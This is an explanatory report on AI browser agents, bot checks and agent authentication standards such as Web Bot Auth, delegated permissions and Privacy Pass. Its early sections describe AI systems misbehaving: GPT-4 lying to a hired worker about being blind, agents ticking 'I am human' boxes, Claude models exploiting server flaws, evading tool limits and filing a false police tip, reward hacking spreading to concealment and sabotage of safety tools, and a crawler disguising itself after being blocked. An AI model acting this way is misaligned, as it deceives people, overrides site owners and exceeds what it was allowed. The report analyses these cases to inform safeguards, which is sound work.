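### A hired worker, a ticked box and a refusal

The best-known case comes from tests of GPT-4 that OpenAI described when it released the model in March 2023. The model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. According to the account quoted by Boing Boing (2023), the worker half-jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

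*The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, which ran the test, explains that people could help the model when it got stuck for reasons that seemed fairly trivial, because the team wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of the models of the time. The test therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 could have hired anyone unaided, though the lie seems to have been the model's own. It is still a good example of the worst way to get past a check, because the model deceived the person who helped it as well as the site. It also used the excuse of people who really can't see the pictures.

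In the second case, an agent got past the check without lying to a worker. In July 2025 a Reddit user posted screenshots, reported by Ars Technica, of ChatGPT Agent doing a routine task. The agent reached Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box, remarked that it had to prove it wasn't a bot, ticked the box, and was not given a puzzle.

The tick proves very little, because Cloudflare's system relies mainly on data it collects about the browser, and this one had evidently passed. Skyvern's cloud agent also ticked Cloudflare's box in almost every run when Ousat and colleagues tested it. But an agent that ticks the box makes the false statement on its label, even if the site's software would have let the agent in anyway.

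Perplexity's Comet, by contrast, declined in every trial when Ousat and colleagues asked it to log in to their test pages and solve any challenge on the way. It cited concerns about bypassing authentication. The researchers interpret this as a deliberate safety policy rather than a lack of ability.

Comet refused to fill in the login forms, so the trials don't show what it would do about a CAPTCHA on a product page. That caution would also inconvenience customers who want help logging in to their own accounts. The companies behind Skyvern and Browser Use, by contrast, document CAPTCHA solving as a built-in feature of their cloud agents, so what an agent does at a check depends heavily on which company's product the user picked.

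### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers restrictions other than CAPTCHAs. Claude models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms they shouldn't have, and reached data meant to require an access token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own tool for fetching pages. In most of these cases, as with a CAPTCHA, the model could either look for a workaround or stop.

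The tasks were mostly ordinary. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한 모델 행동 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, lists web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's public tool. When it ran into an error, it used a flaw in the university's server to run the calculation there. In another case, a model couldn't open a practice form and went to the real one instead.

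Anthropic calls most of the reported behaviour "persistence", which it defines as when Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The report doesn't show that Claude usually does this when it meets a restriction. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they happened. Park says Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, which is enough to turn up quite rare behaviour.

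The case that drew the most attention was a false tip to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicides. The model filled in the page's form as though it might know something about a murder.

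This case isn't a very good example of persistence, because the published accounts don't suggest that any restriction blocked the model. It was told to perform tasks on live pages, and the form was open to anyone. A model with better judgement would have stopped, but limiting the test to fewer websites would also have prevented this.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, so an ordinary spam filter stopped a message that Anthropic's own monitoring had not. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic found out about the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Landymore says the company told the police on 8 October, but CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) and Fortune's report both give the date as 7 October.

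The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable" and demanded stronger safeguards. They also objected to a machine presenting made-up information as if it came from a person who knew about a homicide, an objection that would apply even if Anthropic had called the next morning.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. Because some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies, it notified each agency and briefed the White House. It is also changing how it trains its models, and it has turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case described in the report. That is a good start, but new cases are much harder to catch than known ones.

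An earlier measure is close to the "stop" option, but it is imposed from outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that watches for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent shopping for a customer would need something gentler, since most blocked purchases don't warrant an alarm, but blocking the action before it runs is still right.

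Anthropic also thinks clearer instructions about what each task allowed might have prevented some of the failures. It doesn't rely on this, because real users give ambiguous instructions every day. For example, "Buy these chews" leaves open whether the agent may create an account or tick a box that says it is human.

### Does the habit spread?

One worry is that training agents to get past bot checks will also teach them to get past other restrictions. Anthropic's explanation of its own cases makes this plausible. As Park summarises it, imperfect training environments sometimes reward a model for finding a loophole, so the model learns that workarounds succeed and may use them elsewhere. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

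Experimental evidence suggests that reward hacking can have wider effects. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, about an experimental model trained on coding tasks used in Claude's development. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained or told to.

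In the same paper, the spread depended on how the training presented the loopholes. When the instructions told the model that exploiting them was acceptable, it still exploited them, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. If that holds for browser agents, training an agent on practice CAPTCHAs and telling it that the owner has agreed is less risky than training it on sites whose owners want to keep it out. This inference is tentative because the experiments used coding tasks, not websites.

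Other evidence suggests that the habit can stay fairly narrow. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed more serious incidents, in which Claude had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases were far milder, but they arose in ordinary tasks.

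The evidence partly supports the worry. Models can carry workarounds from training into unrelated tasks, and at least one experimental model went on to much worse behaviour. But none of these studies trained an agent to pass bot checks and then measured what it did at a paywall or login page, which would settle the question.

### What the companies' rules require

When OpenAI announced Operator, the forerunner of ChatGPT Agent, in January 2025, it said the agent was trained to hand control to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. Six months later, ChatGPT Agent ticked the box itself, which is hard to reconcile with that rule unless a checkbox with no puzzle doesn't count as a CAPTCHA.

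According to Anthropic's instructions for using its coding tool, Claude Code, with Chrome, Claude pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to handle it. Google leaves more to developers. According to its October 2025 announcement of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates browsers, developers can require the agent to refuse high-stakes actions, such as bypassing CAPTCHAs, or to ask for confirmation first. Comet's refusals suggest that Perplexity had a rule at least as strict for logins.

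The companies disagree more about robots.txt. Each of the three, along with Meta and Perplexity, has published a name for the program its chatbot uses to fetch a page a user asks about, so sites can recognise the visit. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's program obeyed robots.txt, according to its documentation. Google's and Perplexity's programs generally ignored the file, and Meta reserved the right to bypass it. OpenAI had just changed its documentation to say that the file might not apply. The four companies that allow exceptions give much the same reason, that a person asked for the page.

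These rules apply to programs that fetch single pages, and they cover browser agents poorly. Atlas and Comet look like ordinary Chrome, so a site can't identify them by a published name. Rules about CAPTCHAs have a similar gap. reCAPTCHA v3 has no puzzle for an agent to hand over, and an agent that uses its user's browser may pass the check without ever having to decide what to do.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

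In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of hiding its identity to read pages it had been told not to access. Some of Cloudflare's customers had blocked Perplexity's named programs and found that Perplexity could still describe their pages. Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, with robots.txt files that disallowed all bots. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity's chatbot about these sites, the chatbot gave detailed answers.

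Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's named programs, further requests arrived labeled as Chrome on a Mac, from network addresses Perplexity hadn't published. It put these at 3 to 6 million a day. ChatGPT, given the same test, read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the disguised visits.

Perplexity replied that a user's assistant is not a crawler. It argued that a crawler collects pages in bulk and stores them, while an assistant fetches a page because a person has just asked about it, much as a browser would. It also said that most of the millions of requests Cloudflare had attributed to it came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity used only occasionally.

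Perplexity has a point about the first part. Cloudflare ran its test by asking questions, so it triggered the kind of visits Perplexity described and didn't show bulk crawling. Cloudflare has since accepted the distinction in its own controls, which put agents and training crawlers in separate categories.

But the reply doesn't address the disguise. If a person's request entitles an assistant to read a page, the assistant can make that case under its own name. Changing names after a refusal takes the decision away from the site, whichever category the visitor belongs to. The disagreement over BrowserBase is about how often this happened, and it doesn't explain how the chatbot could answer questions about the test sites. Amazon later sued Perplexity over similar complaints about Comet.

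### Is a check a refusal or a mistake?

An agent usually can't tell from a bot check why it was stopped. It sees much the same page whether a shop refuses all agents, as Amazon does, or has mistaken it for a scraper.

The agent should stop and tell its user, even though many of these blocks are mistakes and a customer could argue for pressing on. An agent that gets past every check that is probably a mistake will also get past Amazon's, which is deliberate. And if agents get through quietly, a shop never learns that its check turns customers away. When an agent stops, the shop loses a sale, which gives it a reason to fix the problem.

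The right response also depends on what the check protects. An agent that wrongly gets past one to read a public price does little harm. A form that creates an account, places an order or accuses somebody of murder can do much more, so before submitting one the agent should need its user's clear approval as well as access to the page. The Philadelphia form apparently had no check that stopped the model, so an agent can't treat the absence of a check as permission either.

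The strongest objection to this restraint is that sites often treat agents worse when they are honest about being agents. A site can easily block an agent it recognises, as Amazon did with ChatGPT Agent, or show it a false page, as SPLX's test website did.

Suppose that 10% of shops block any agent that identifies itself, but only 2% recognise and block one that doesn't. An operator who switches from hiding to disclosure then loses access to 8% of shops, and its customers may move to a rival that still hides. These numbers are invented, but disclosure does get agents blocked more often. This explains why operators hide their agents but doesn't excuse it. A shop is entitled to refuse agents even when that is inconvenient, and every disguised agent gives other shops a reason to block agents more aggressively.

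A site that prefers honest agents can reward them for identifying themselves. For example, a shop could let a declared agent read its catalogue, or tell an agent it refuses what the agent may do instead. But any scraper can copy a declared name, so the shop will reward impostors too until it can check who sent each agent.

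## How can an agent prove who runs it and what its user allowed?

An operator can prove that a request came from its agent by signing the request. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta now sign at least some of their agents' requests. Proving which user sent the agent, or what that user allowed, is much harder because the main draft standard for signing covers neither. An agent that runs in its user's own browser may prove nothing, because it looks like the user to the site.

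### Operator, user and permission

When an agent tries to order dental chews from an online pet shop, the shop may want to know which company operates the agent, which customer sent it, and what that customer allowed it to buy. Each of these needs its own evidence. Even if the shop can verify that OpenAI's agent sent the request, the customer may be someone it banned for fraud last week. A regular customer may only have asked the agent to compare prices.

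People often confuse the three because an ordinary visit seems to settle them at once. When someone logs in and presses "Buy", the shop assumes the account's owner is there and wants the order. With an agent, a company's software presses the button, perhaps hours after the customer gave it the task.

### Why names and address lists failed

Well-behaved bots have usually identified themselves by name, network address, or both. The name is weak evidence because any program can copy it. Meunier and Major (2026) also point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of the Web Bot Auth standard, that an agent built on Chrome's code may have to call itself Chrome so that pages display properly. This makes it harder for the agent to give its own name in the same place.

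An operator can also publish the network addresses of its machines. But most operators rent those machines from a cloud provider, which shares addresses between customers and reassigns them over time. Rijo writes that a list of these addresses is out of date a week later. An operator could buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. Even an accurate list may identify only a cloud-browser platform that runs agents for many companies.

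A password shared between the operator and each site would be harder to fake, but the operator would have to arrange one with every site its agents might visit and replace it everywhere if it leaked. In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed two cryptographic alternatives. A bot could sign each request, an approach that developed into Web Bot Auth, or it could present a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection.

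### How Web Bot Auth works

The operator first creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. Software with the private key can produce a signature for any text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, but can't produce a new signature. A site can therefore verify an operator it has never dealt with, without a shared secret.

The operator publishes its public keys in a directory, a file at a fixed location on a domain it controls. Each request carries three extra headers, which are lines of information sent with it. Signature-Agent gives the directory's location. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's creation and expiry times, and the public key that verifies it. Signature contains the signature itself.

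The table shows an invented request from an agent whose operator owns the domain operator.example.

| Part of the request | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Page requested | shop.example/dental-chews | What the agent wants to see |
| Signature-Agent | operator.example | Where the operator publishes its keys |
| Parts covered | The site's name and Signature-Agent | What nobody can change without breaking the signature |
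| Created | 10:00:00 | When the agent signed the request |
| Expires | 10:01:00 | When the signature stops working |
| Key ID | A code calculated from the public key | Which key in the directory to use |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Separates this from signatures made for other purposes |
| Signature | A long string of characters | The proof |

When the request arrives, the shop fetches the directory from operator.example, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key that matches the key ID. Then it reconstructs the signed text from the request it received, including the shop's own name, and checks the signature against that text. If the signature is valid and it isn't yet 10:01:00, somebody with a private key for operator.example signed the request. The shop can then log, limit or block operator.example much as it would an IP address.

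Most shops won't need to write software for this, because a service such as Cloudflare can check signatures for all the sites behind it.

The Signature-Agent header is unverified until the shop has obtained the operator's key and checked the signature, and Meunier and Major forbid sites from basing any policy on it before then. They also require a site to remember which directory each key came from. Suppose an impostor publishes a key at impostor.example, the shop stores it, and the impostor then signs a request that names operator.example. If the shop remembers keys but not their directories, it will recognise the key, accept the signature and attribute the visit to operator.example.

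Jonathan Hoyland raised a related worry at a November 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. He pointed out that anyone can publish somebody else's public key at their own address (IETF minutes, 2025). They still can't sign anything, because they don't have the private key. Under the current draft, they also can't take credit for the key owner's requests, because each signature covers the directory address it names.

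Sometimes the shop can't fetch the directory, for example because the operator's server is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to label the request "unverified", not "invalid", and to weigh it alongside their other bot checks. Otherwise, one outage could make all of an operator's legitimate agents look like impostors.

### What someone can do with a copied signature

Suppose someone copies the sample request at 10:00:20, perhaps from a server log. If they send it to bank.example, the bank reconstructs the signed text with its own name in it. The signature was made for shop.example, so it doesn't match, and the bank rejects the request.

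If an attacker sends the copy back to shop.example before 10:01:00, it passes. This is called a *replay*. The sample signature covers the site's name but not the page, so the attacker can also use it to request a different page or submit a form.

An operator can prevent such changes by signing more of the request. The draft lets the signature cover the page address and the method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting a form. To protect a form's contents, the agent must also send and sign a digest, a code calculated from those contents. Meunier and Major leave all this optional, partly because most bots only fetch pages. That is reasonable for a crawler, but an agent that places orders should sign the order too.

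An attacker could still replay the exact request until its signature expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. According to Rijo, Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has already been used. A site can make that check by requiring a *nonce*, a value that works only once, but then all its servers must share a record of the values already used.

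Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote to an IETF mailing list that he and his colleague Hoyland were concerned about the method's security. He proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail. But Meunier and Major deliberately keep signatures independent of the connection so that they still work after passing through a proxy, which many sites use.

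A stolen private key is more serious than a copied signature, because the thief can sign new requests. The draft has no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies. The sample directory in the draft allows sites to keep a copy for 24 hours, so the thief could keep impersonating the operator for up to a day.

Even when everything works, the signature only identifies a domain. It doesn't show whether the company behind it is trustworthy. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its domain and register another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. A new domain starts without a good reputation, so a site can limit it until it has behaved well for a while.

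### The standard is behind schedule

The IETF set up a working group for Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. Its charter, on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, includes agents that act for users but excludes authenticating those users, assigning reputations to bots, and detecting bots that don't take part.

The group was supposed to send two technical specifications to the committee that approves IETF standards by 30 April 2026, and a guide to running the system by 31 August. It missed all three milestones. The document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted the signature draft on 1 September. Rijo notes that the group had no documents of its own until then.

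Part of the delay came from disagreement about the group's purpose. At the November 2025 meeting, three participants objected to the drafts and wanted the group to define the problem and its uses first. One of them, Brian Campbell, thought certificates exchanged at the start of a connection would require fewer resources than signatures. The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July meeting listed 40 minutes each for the signature draft and a rival proposal for anonymous authentication, which would not require a bot to reveal its identity.

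The September draft may still change. Companies that already sign requests will probably have to update their software, as some did when the draft changed the format of the Signature-Agent header. Meunier and Major say sites may accept the old format because some deployments still send it.

### Who signs requests

Cloudflare began using the method long before the IETF adopted it. In August 2025 it introduced a category called *signed agents*. Lee explains that to qualify, an agent must act at users' direction, run on a platform that signs its requests, and follow Cloudflare's policy. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT Agent, Block's Goose, and the cloud-browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

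An agent that signs its requests can still look automated to bot detection. Cloudflare's own cloud browser, Browser Rendering, signs its requests and always gets a bot score of 1, at the automated end of the scale. A shop that blocks low scores will block Browser Rendering unless the shop makes an exception for signed agents.

A signature may also identify only the platform, not the company that built the agent. Amazon Web Services, for example, signs browser traffic from its AgentCore platform with one key for the whole service. Rijo reports that Amazon plans to add separate keys for each customer. Without them, a site that has trouble with one AgentCore customer can't use the signature to block only that customer.

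Google is more cautious about signatures. According to Rijo, it published instructions for verifying its Google-Agent in May 2026, but it calls the system experimental and signs only some requests. It tells sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and treat signatures as extra evidence. Cloudflare doesn't require signatures either. Its current policy lets a user-directed agent become "Verified" if it has a published address list and a stable name, behaves well, and obeys robots.txt.

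*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October 2026. Meta didn't announce the change. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-management company, noticed it in DataDome's traffic and thinks Meta is testing the method. Muse runs on cloud servers and had not previously identified itself, so signing makes it much easier to distinguish from an impostor.

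Segura said that relatively few of Meta's requests carried signatures, but gave no percentage. He concluded that sites still need browser fingerprinting. That conclusion serves DataDome's interests, but it is also a fair inference if most requests remain unsigned. We can't tell from his observation or Google's description of a "subset" what share of all agent traffic operators sign.

### How one user can ruin an operator's reputation

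Signatures make it easy for a site to block an operator, but doing so can shut out many honest users. Suppose 2,000 customers use the same cloud agent to visit a shop, and each sends five requests a day. One of them switches to testing stolen payment cards and sends 500. The shop now gets 10,495 requests a day from the operator, nearly 5% of them fraudulent. If it blocks any operator with more than 2% fraud, the other 1,999 customers lose access. Any site that treats everyone using a shared agent as a single visitor has this problem.

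Google raised this issue before the working group existed. In *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), presented at an IETF meeting that July, the company asked for a way to tell an operator's users apart by pseudonym. reCAPTCHA could then connect a user's visits without learning who the user is. In the example, the shop could block the thief's pseudonym without blocking the operator's other users.

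Google also wanted sites and operators to tell each other about bad users. An operator usually knows more about a customer than a shop does, such as how they paid for the agent and what else they have asked it to do. The operator also has a reason to act, because a bad user lowers the operator's reputation with the services that screen visitors.

The current draft of Web Bot Auth doesn't include any of this. It lets an agent sign extra headers, so an operator could add a pseudonym there, but it doesn't define one. Meunier and Major also warn against giving each person their own signing key, because sites could use it to track that person.

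Cloudflare's Hashed User ID feature lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Hashing turns information, such as an account number, into a code. The same input always produces the same code, so a site can recognise a returning user without seeing the account number.

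In the same November 2026 post, Cloudflare proposes that users and sites keep the same relationship and security responsibilities when an agent acts for the user. For example, a banned customer shouldn't get back in by sending an agent. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take its ideas to standards bodies, but hasn't named the members.

If an abusive user can open a new account with the agent's operator for free, they can get a new user label and start again, just as they can with free accounts on a site. The label's usefulness therefore depends on how well the operator checks new customers. A dishonest operator could also give an abusive user a new label every day, so a site still has to watch the operator's overall record.

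The design also affects privacy. If a user has the same label on every site, one shop can warn others about a user it has banned, but the shops can also combine their records of what the user does. A separate label for each site prevents shops from combining records this way, but lets a thief banned at one shop start afresh at the next.

### Recording what the user allowed

*Delegation* means that a user grants an agent limited authority in a form that a site can check. The usual alternative is to let the agent log in as the user, which lets it do everything the user can. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a company blog post, gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and exports a firm's customer list at 2 a.m. The firm's records attribute the export to an employee, with no sign that an agent did it.

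Much of the technology for doing better already exists. OAuth, a standard nearly two decades old, lets someone give an application access to, say, their calendar without giving it their password. The application receives a *token*, a digital pass that it presents with each request. An extension from January 2020 allows the token to name both the user who granted the authority and the software acting for them. A site that accepts such a token can record that an agent placed an order on a customer's behalf. Darinor believes that most agent software still doesn't use the extension.

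A site that knows both parties still needs to know what the agent may do. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends that each permission specify the allowed actions, a spending limit, and an expiry time. Before any consequential action, the site should check who sent the request, whether the permission covers that exact action, and whether the user has cancelled the permission. The site should also apply its own limits, such as asking the user to confirm an unusual order, and send the user a receipt.

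The IETF is also working on this. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings where the OAuth group examined whether its old assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. The IETF's November meeting in San Francisco included an exploratory session on delegation and on tracing what agents do, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). Such sessions usually come before a working group, so a finished standard is probably a long way off.

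### A purchase capped at $25

Payment companies have moved faster. Cloudflare (2025) announced in October that Visa, Mastercard and American Express would use Web Bot Auth in their systems for agent purchases, and Mastercard's system has since handled the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. Loosemore thinks such schemes show how a customer's signed instructions might work with a strictly limited way to pay and good records.

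In a hypothetical purchase using those parts, a customer asks an agent on Monday to buy one bag of dental chews for at most $25, including delivery, by 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The customer's bank shows these terms in its own app, and the customer approves them. The bank then signs a permission naming the agent's operator and creates a single-use card number with a $25 limit.

The agent finds a bag for $19 plus $4 delivery. It sends the order and the permission to the shop, and the operator signs the request. The shop checks the operator's signature, then the bank's. It confirms that the permission names this operator, hasn't expired, and covers one bag of chews for $23. When the shop charges the card, the bank checks the amount again. The customer gets a receipt that lists the item, the seller, the price, the time and the permission used.

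If delivery had cost $12, the total would have been $31, and an honest shop would have refused the order. A dishonest shop might have ignored the permission and tried to charge $31, but the bank would have declined the charge. Somebody who stole the permission couldn't use it through another operator's agent at an honest shop, because the names wouldn't match.

The shop and the bank can't check the same things, so a good system needs both.

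| Limit | Can the shop check it? | Can the bank check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 for one order | Yes | Yes |
| Up to $25 across all shops | No, it sees only its own orders | Yes |
| Dental chews only | Yes | Usually not, because it sees the seller and the amount |
| No orders after 6 p.m. on Tuesday | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelled by the customer | Only if it asks whoever keeps the record | Yes, if the customer cancels through the bank |

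A total spending limit is particularly easy to get wrong. If the permission only capped each order at $25 and the card worked more than once, a faulty agent could place a $23 order at each of ten shops. Each shop would see a valid order, but the customer would owe $230.

Cancelling a permission also involves a trade-off. If the shop checks only the expiry time, a customer who cancels on Monday could still receive an order the agent places on Tuesday. If the shop checks every order with the bank, cancellation takes effect at once, but each purchase depends on the bank's system being available. Permissions that last only an hour or so avoid most of this problem, though the customer has to approve long tasks repeatedly.

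If the operator alone writes and signs the permission, the shop has only the operator's word that the customer agreed. A signature from the bank or the customer's own device gives the shop evidence that the operator can't forge. This is most useful in a dispute, when a customer says they never wanted the chews or the shop says the customer approved a more expensive bag.

Other tasks are harder to express as limits that a site can check. A user who tells an agent to "challenge my parking fine" hasn't said whether it may admit that the car was there or accept a reduced penalty. Loosemore considers turning such instructions into enforceable limits the new problem, and doesn't yet know whether methods used for payments will work for benefits, health or housing.

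### Verified agents can still do harm

A site that knows who operates an agent still doesn't know whether the agent is about to do something harmful. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) criticises the whole effort to identify agents for this reason, and the people behind Web Bot Auth largely agree. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show whether an agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Cloudflare says that preventing abuse requires knowing a visitor's intent and behaviour.

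If a deceptive page hijacks an agent, the operator's software will keep signing the agent's requests, because the operator is still sending them, and the user's permission will still be genuine. A shop that relaxes its other checks for verified agents would therefore be easier to attack than one that doesn't use Web Bot Auth.

The best reply is that limits on an agent's actions don't depend on its intentions. In the dental-chew example, a hijacked agent might try to buy a $400 television, but the shop should refuse the order and the bank will decline the payment. Loosemore also argues that the checks exist for agents that don't respect their permissions, since an honest agent would do so anyway. Identity still helps, because a site needs to know which agent a permission belongs to and whom to contact when something goes wrong.

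A spending cap gives less protection against harms that stay within it. If one page made 10,000 agents each spend $23 on worthless chews sold by an attacker, customers would lose $230,000. A bank or shop would have to notice the pattern across many small orders, much as fraud departments already do.

Spending limits also don't prevent an agent from revealing private information or sending a false report. The site needs to limit what the agent can read and submit, and it needs a way to undo mistakes, such as refunding an order. Some mistakes can't be undone, for example when an attacker has already copied a customer list.

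Asking the customer to confirm a purchase helps only if they see accurate details. A hijacked agent could describe a $400 television as a bag of chews, so the request for approval should come from the shop or the bank and show the real item and price.

### Agents in the user's own browser

All this works best for cloud agents, whose operators control the machines and can keep a private key on them. An agent in the user's browser runs on a computer that the operator doesn't control. If the operator put the same key in every copy of its software, somebody would probably extract it and sign requests as the operator. The operator could give each user a separate key, but sites might then use that key to track the user. Or the agent could send each request to the operator for signing, which would slow the agent down and show the operator which pages the user visits.

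Local agents may be able to sign their requests too. Block designed Goose to run on the user's own machine, and it was among Cloudflare's first signed agents. In its 2025 presentation, Google also asked for a method that would work for agents in browsers and on people's own hardware. A local agent that signed only its own requests could help with handovers, because the site would know which steps the agent took and which the user took.

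But an agent that doesn't want to identify itself can leave the signature out, and its requests then look like the user's. Meunier and Major warn that a site can't use a missing signature to distinguish people from bots, since most web requests are unsigned. Loosemore's diagram of the checks includes the rule "No signature, no entry", which can work for a service meant only for agents but would turn away nearly every human customer on a shop's ordinary website.

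Loosemore proposes handling undeclared agents by protecting consequential actions, whoever performs them. A shop could apply the same spending limit to everyone and ask for fresh confirmation before sending an expensive order to a new address. The confirmation has to reach the customer somewhere the agent can't act for them. A code sent by email doesn't work if the agent can read the customer's inbox. A request in a banking app on the customer's phone is safer for now, but Loosemore points out that some agents already operate inside phone apps.

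## Who is shut out or tracked when sites demand proof?

Bot checks already shut out some disabled people, VPN users and people with uncommon browsers, and sites can use the information the checks collect to track everyone else. An *anonymous credential*, which proves one fact about a visitor without revealing their identity, could reduce both problems. How well it would work depends largely on who may issue the credentials, which the companies behind the main proposal haven't decided.

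### What today's checks cost

A CAPTCHA tests a visitor's eyesight or hearing as well as whether they are human. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards, has warned about this since 2003 in its note *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*. Blind people can't solve a picture puzzle. An audio version helps some of them, but not people who are also deaf, and the distortion meant to confuse software makes recordings hard for anyone to follow. People with dyslexia or cognitive disabilities can also be unable to solve the puzzles. A browser agent could help some of these people use a badly designed online shop, but the shop's bot check may then block the agent.

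Background checks cause trouble for different people, including those who use privacy tools. A VPN relays its customers' traffic through shared servers to hide their addresses. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) says that VPN users are more likely to be blocked, and that a browser's reading mode can alter its fingerprint enough to stop a page from loading. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, describes similar treatment of people who use private windows or protection against fingerprinting. Neither company says how often this happens, and both are promoting an alternative. But the cause is fairly clear, since these tools hide details that bot detection relies on.

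Cloudflare reports that the five most common browsers account for 94% of traffic at its bot checks. More than 100 others make up the remaining 6%, each with less than 1%. A developer whose browser has trouble with the checks can apply to a Cloudflare programme for help, but has to sign an agreement first.

People who avoid fingerprinting often have to give up their privacy in another way. Mozilla reports that many sites now ask first-time visitors to give an email address, log in or turn off their VPN. An email address can link someone's visits to different sites even better than a fingerprint can, since people rarely change it.

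### Cloudflare's trilemma

In April 2026 Cloudflare described the difficulty as a trilemma, in which a system for accessing the web can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of the three at once. A decentralised system has no single gatekeeper deciding who takes part, and an accountable one prevents visitors who abuse a site from escaping the consequences by returning under a new name.

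The web is decentralised and anonymous by default. Anyone can write a browser and visit a site without giving a name, which also means a blocked visitor can return with a new account.

Cloudflare's example of a decentralised and accountable system is the "Log in with" button, which lets people sign in to one company's site with an account from another. This isn't a very good example, because a few large companies provide most of those accounts. Web Bot Auth fits better, because any operator can sign its requests, but the signatures also let a site identify which operators to block.

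Cloudflare thinks that combining anonymity with accountability probably requires rules and someone to enforce them, and that no widely used system makes the same party both anonymous and accountable. Apple's Private Access Tokens come close. Since 2022, Apple has given its devices limited batches of single-use tokens, which sites accept without being able to link one visit to another. Mozilla says these tokens have shown that rate limits work. But Apple decides which devices qualify, and a site can't cancel an abuser's remaining tokens.

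There is a good argument that the three properties conflict to some extent, though Cloudflare doesn't prove that all three are incompatible. If visitors are anonymous, blocking one only works when something limits how many new identities each visitor can get. An abuser who could issue their own identities would never run out, so sites have to trust some issuers and refuse others.

A site could trust hundreds of issuers, although each one would give abusers another source of identities. For example, if a site allows 50 requests a day for each identity, someone with accounts at four issuers gets 200, and someone with accounts at 40 gets 2,000. The trilemma is therefore better understood as a trade-off among three properties than as a strict choice of two. Cloudflare seems to agree, since it calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web and still wants the other two properties. Rescorla and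 Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, also aim to let sites limit agents' requests without tying each request to a particular sender.

### How Privacy Pass works

Engineers developed Privacy Pass in 2018 to spare users of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, from repeated CAPTCHAs. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes the standard version, which has four roles. The client is usually a browser, and the site decides whether to admit it. An attester checks something about the client, and an issuer signs tokens for clients that pass.

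When a browser visits a pet shop's website, the shop asks for a token from an issuer it trusts. If the browser doesn't have one, the attester checks the browser, for example by setting a CAPTCHA or examining the device. The browser then asks the issuer for a signature, turns the reply into a token and gives it to the shop. The shop checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the token before. One company can be both attester and issuer.

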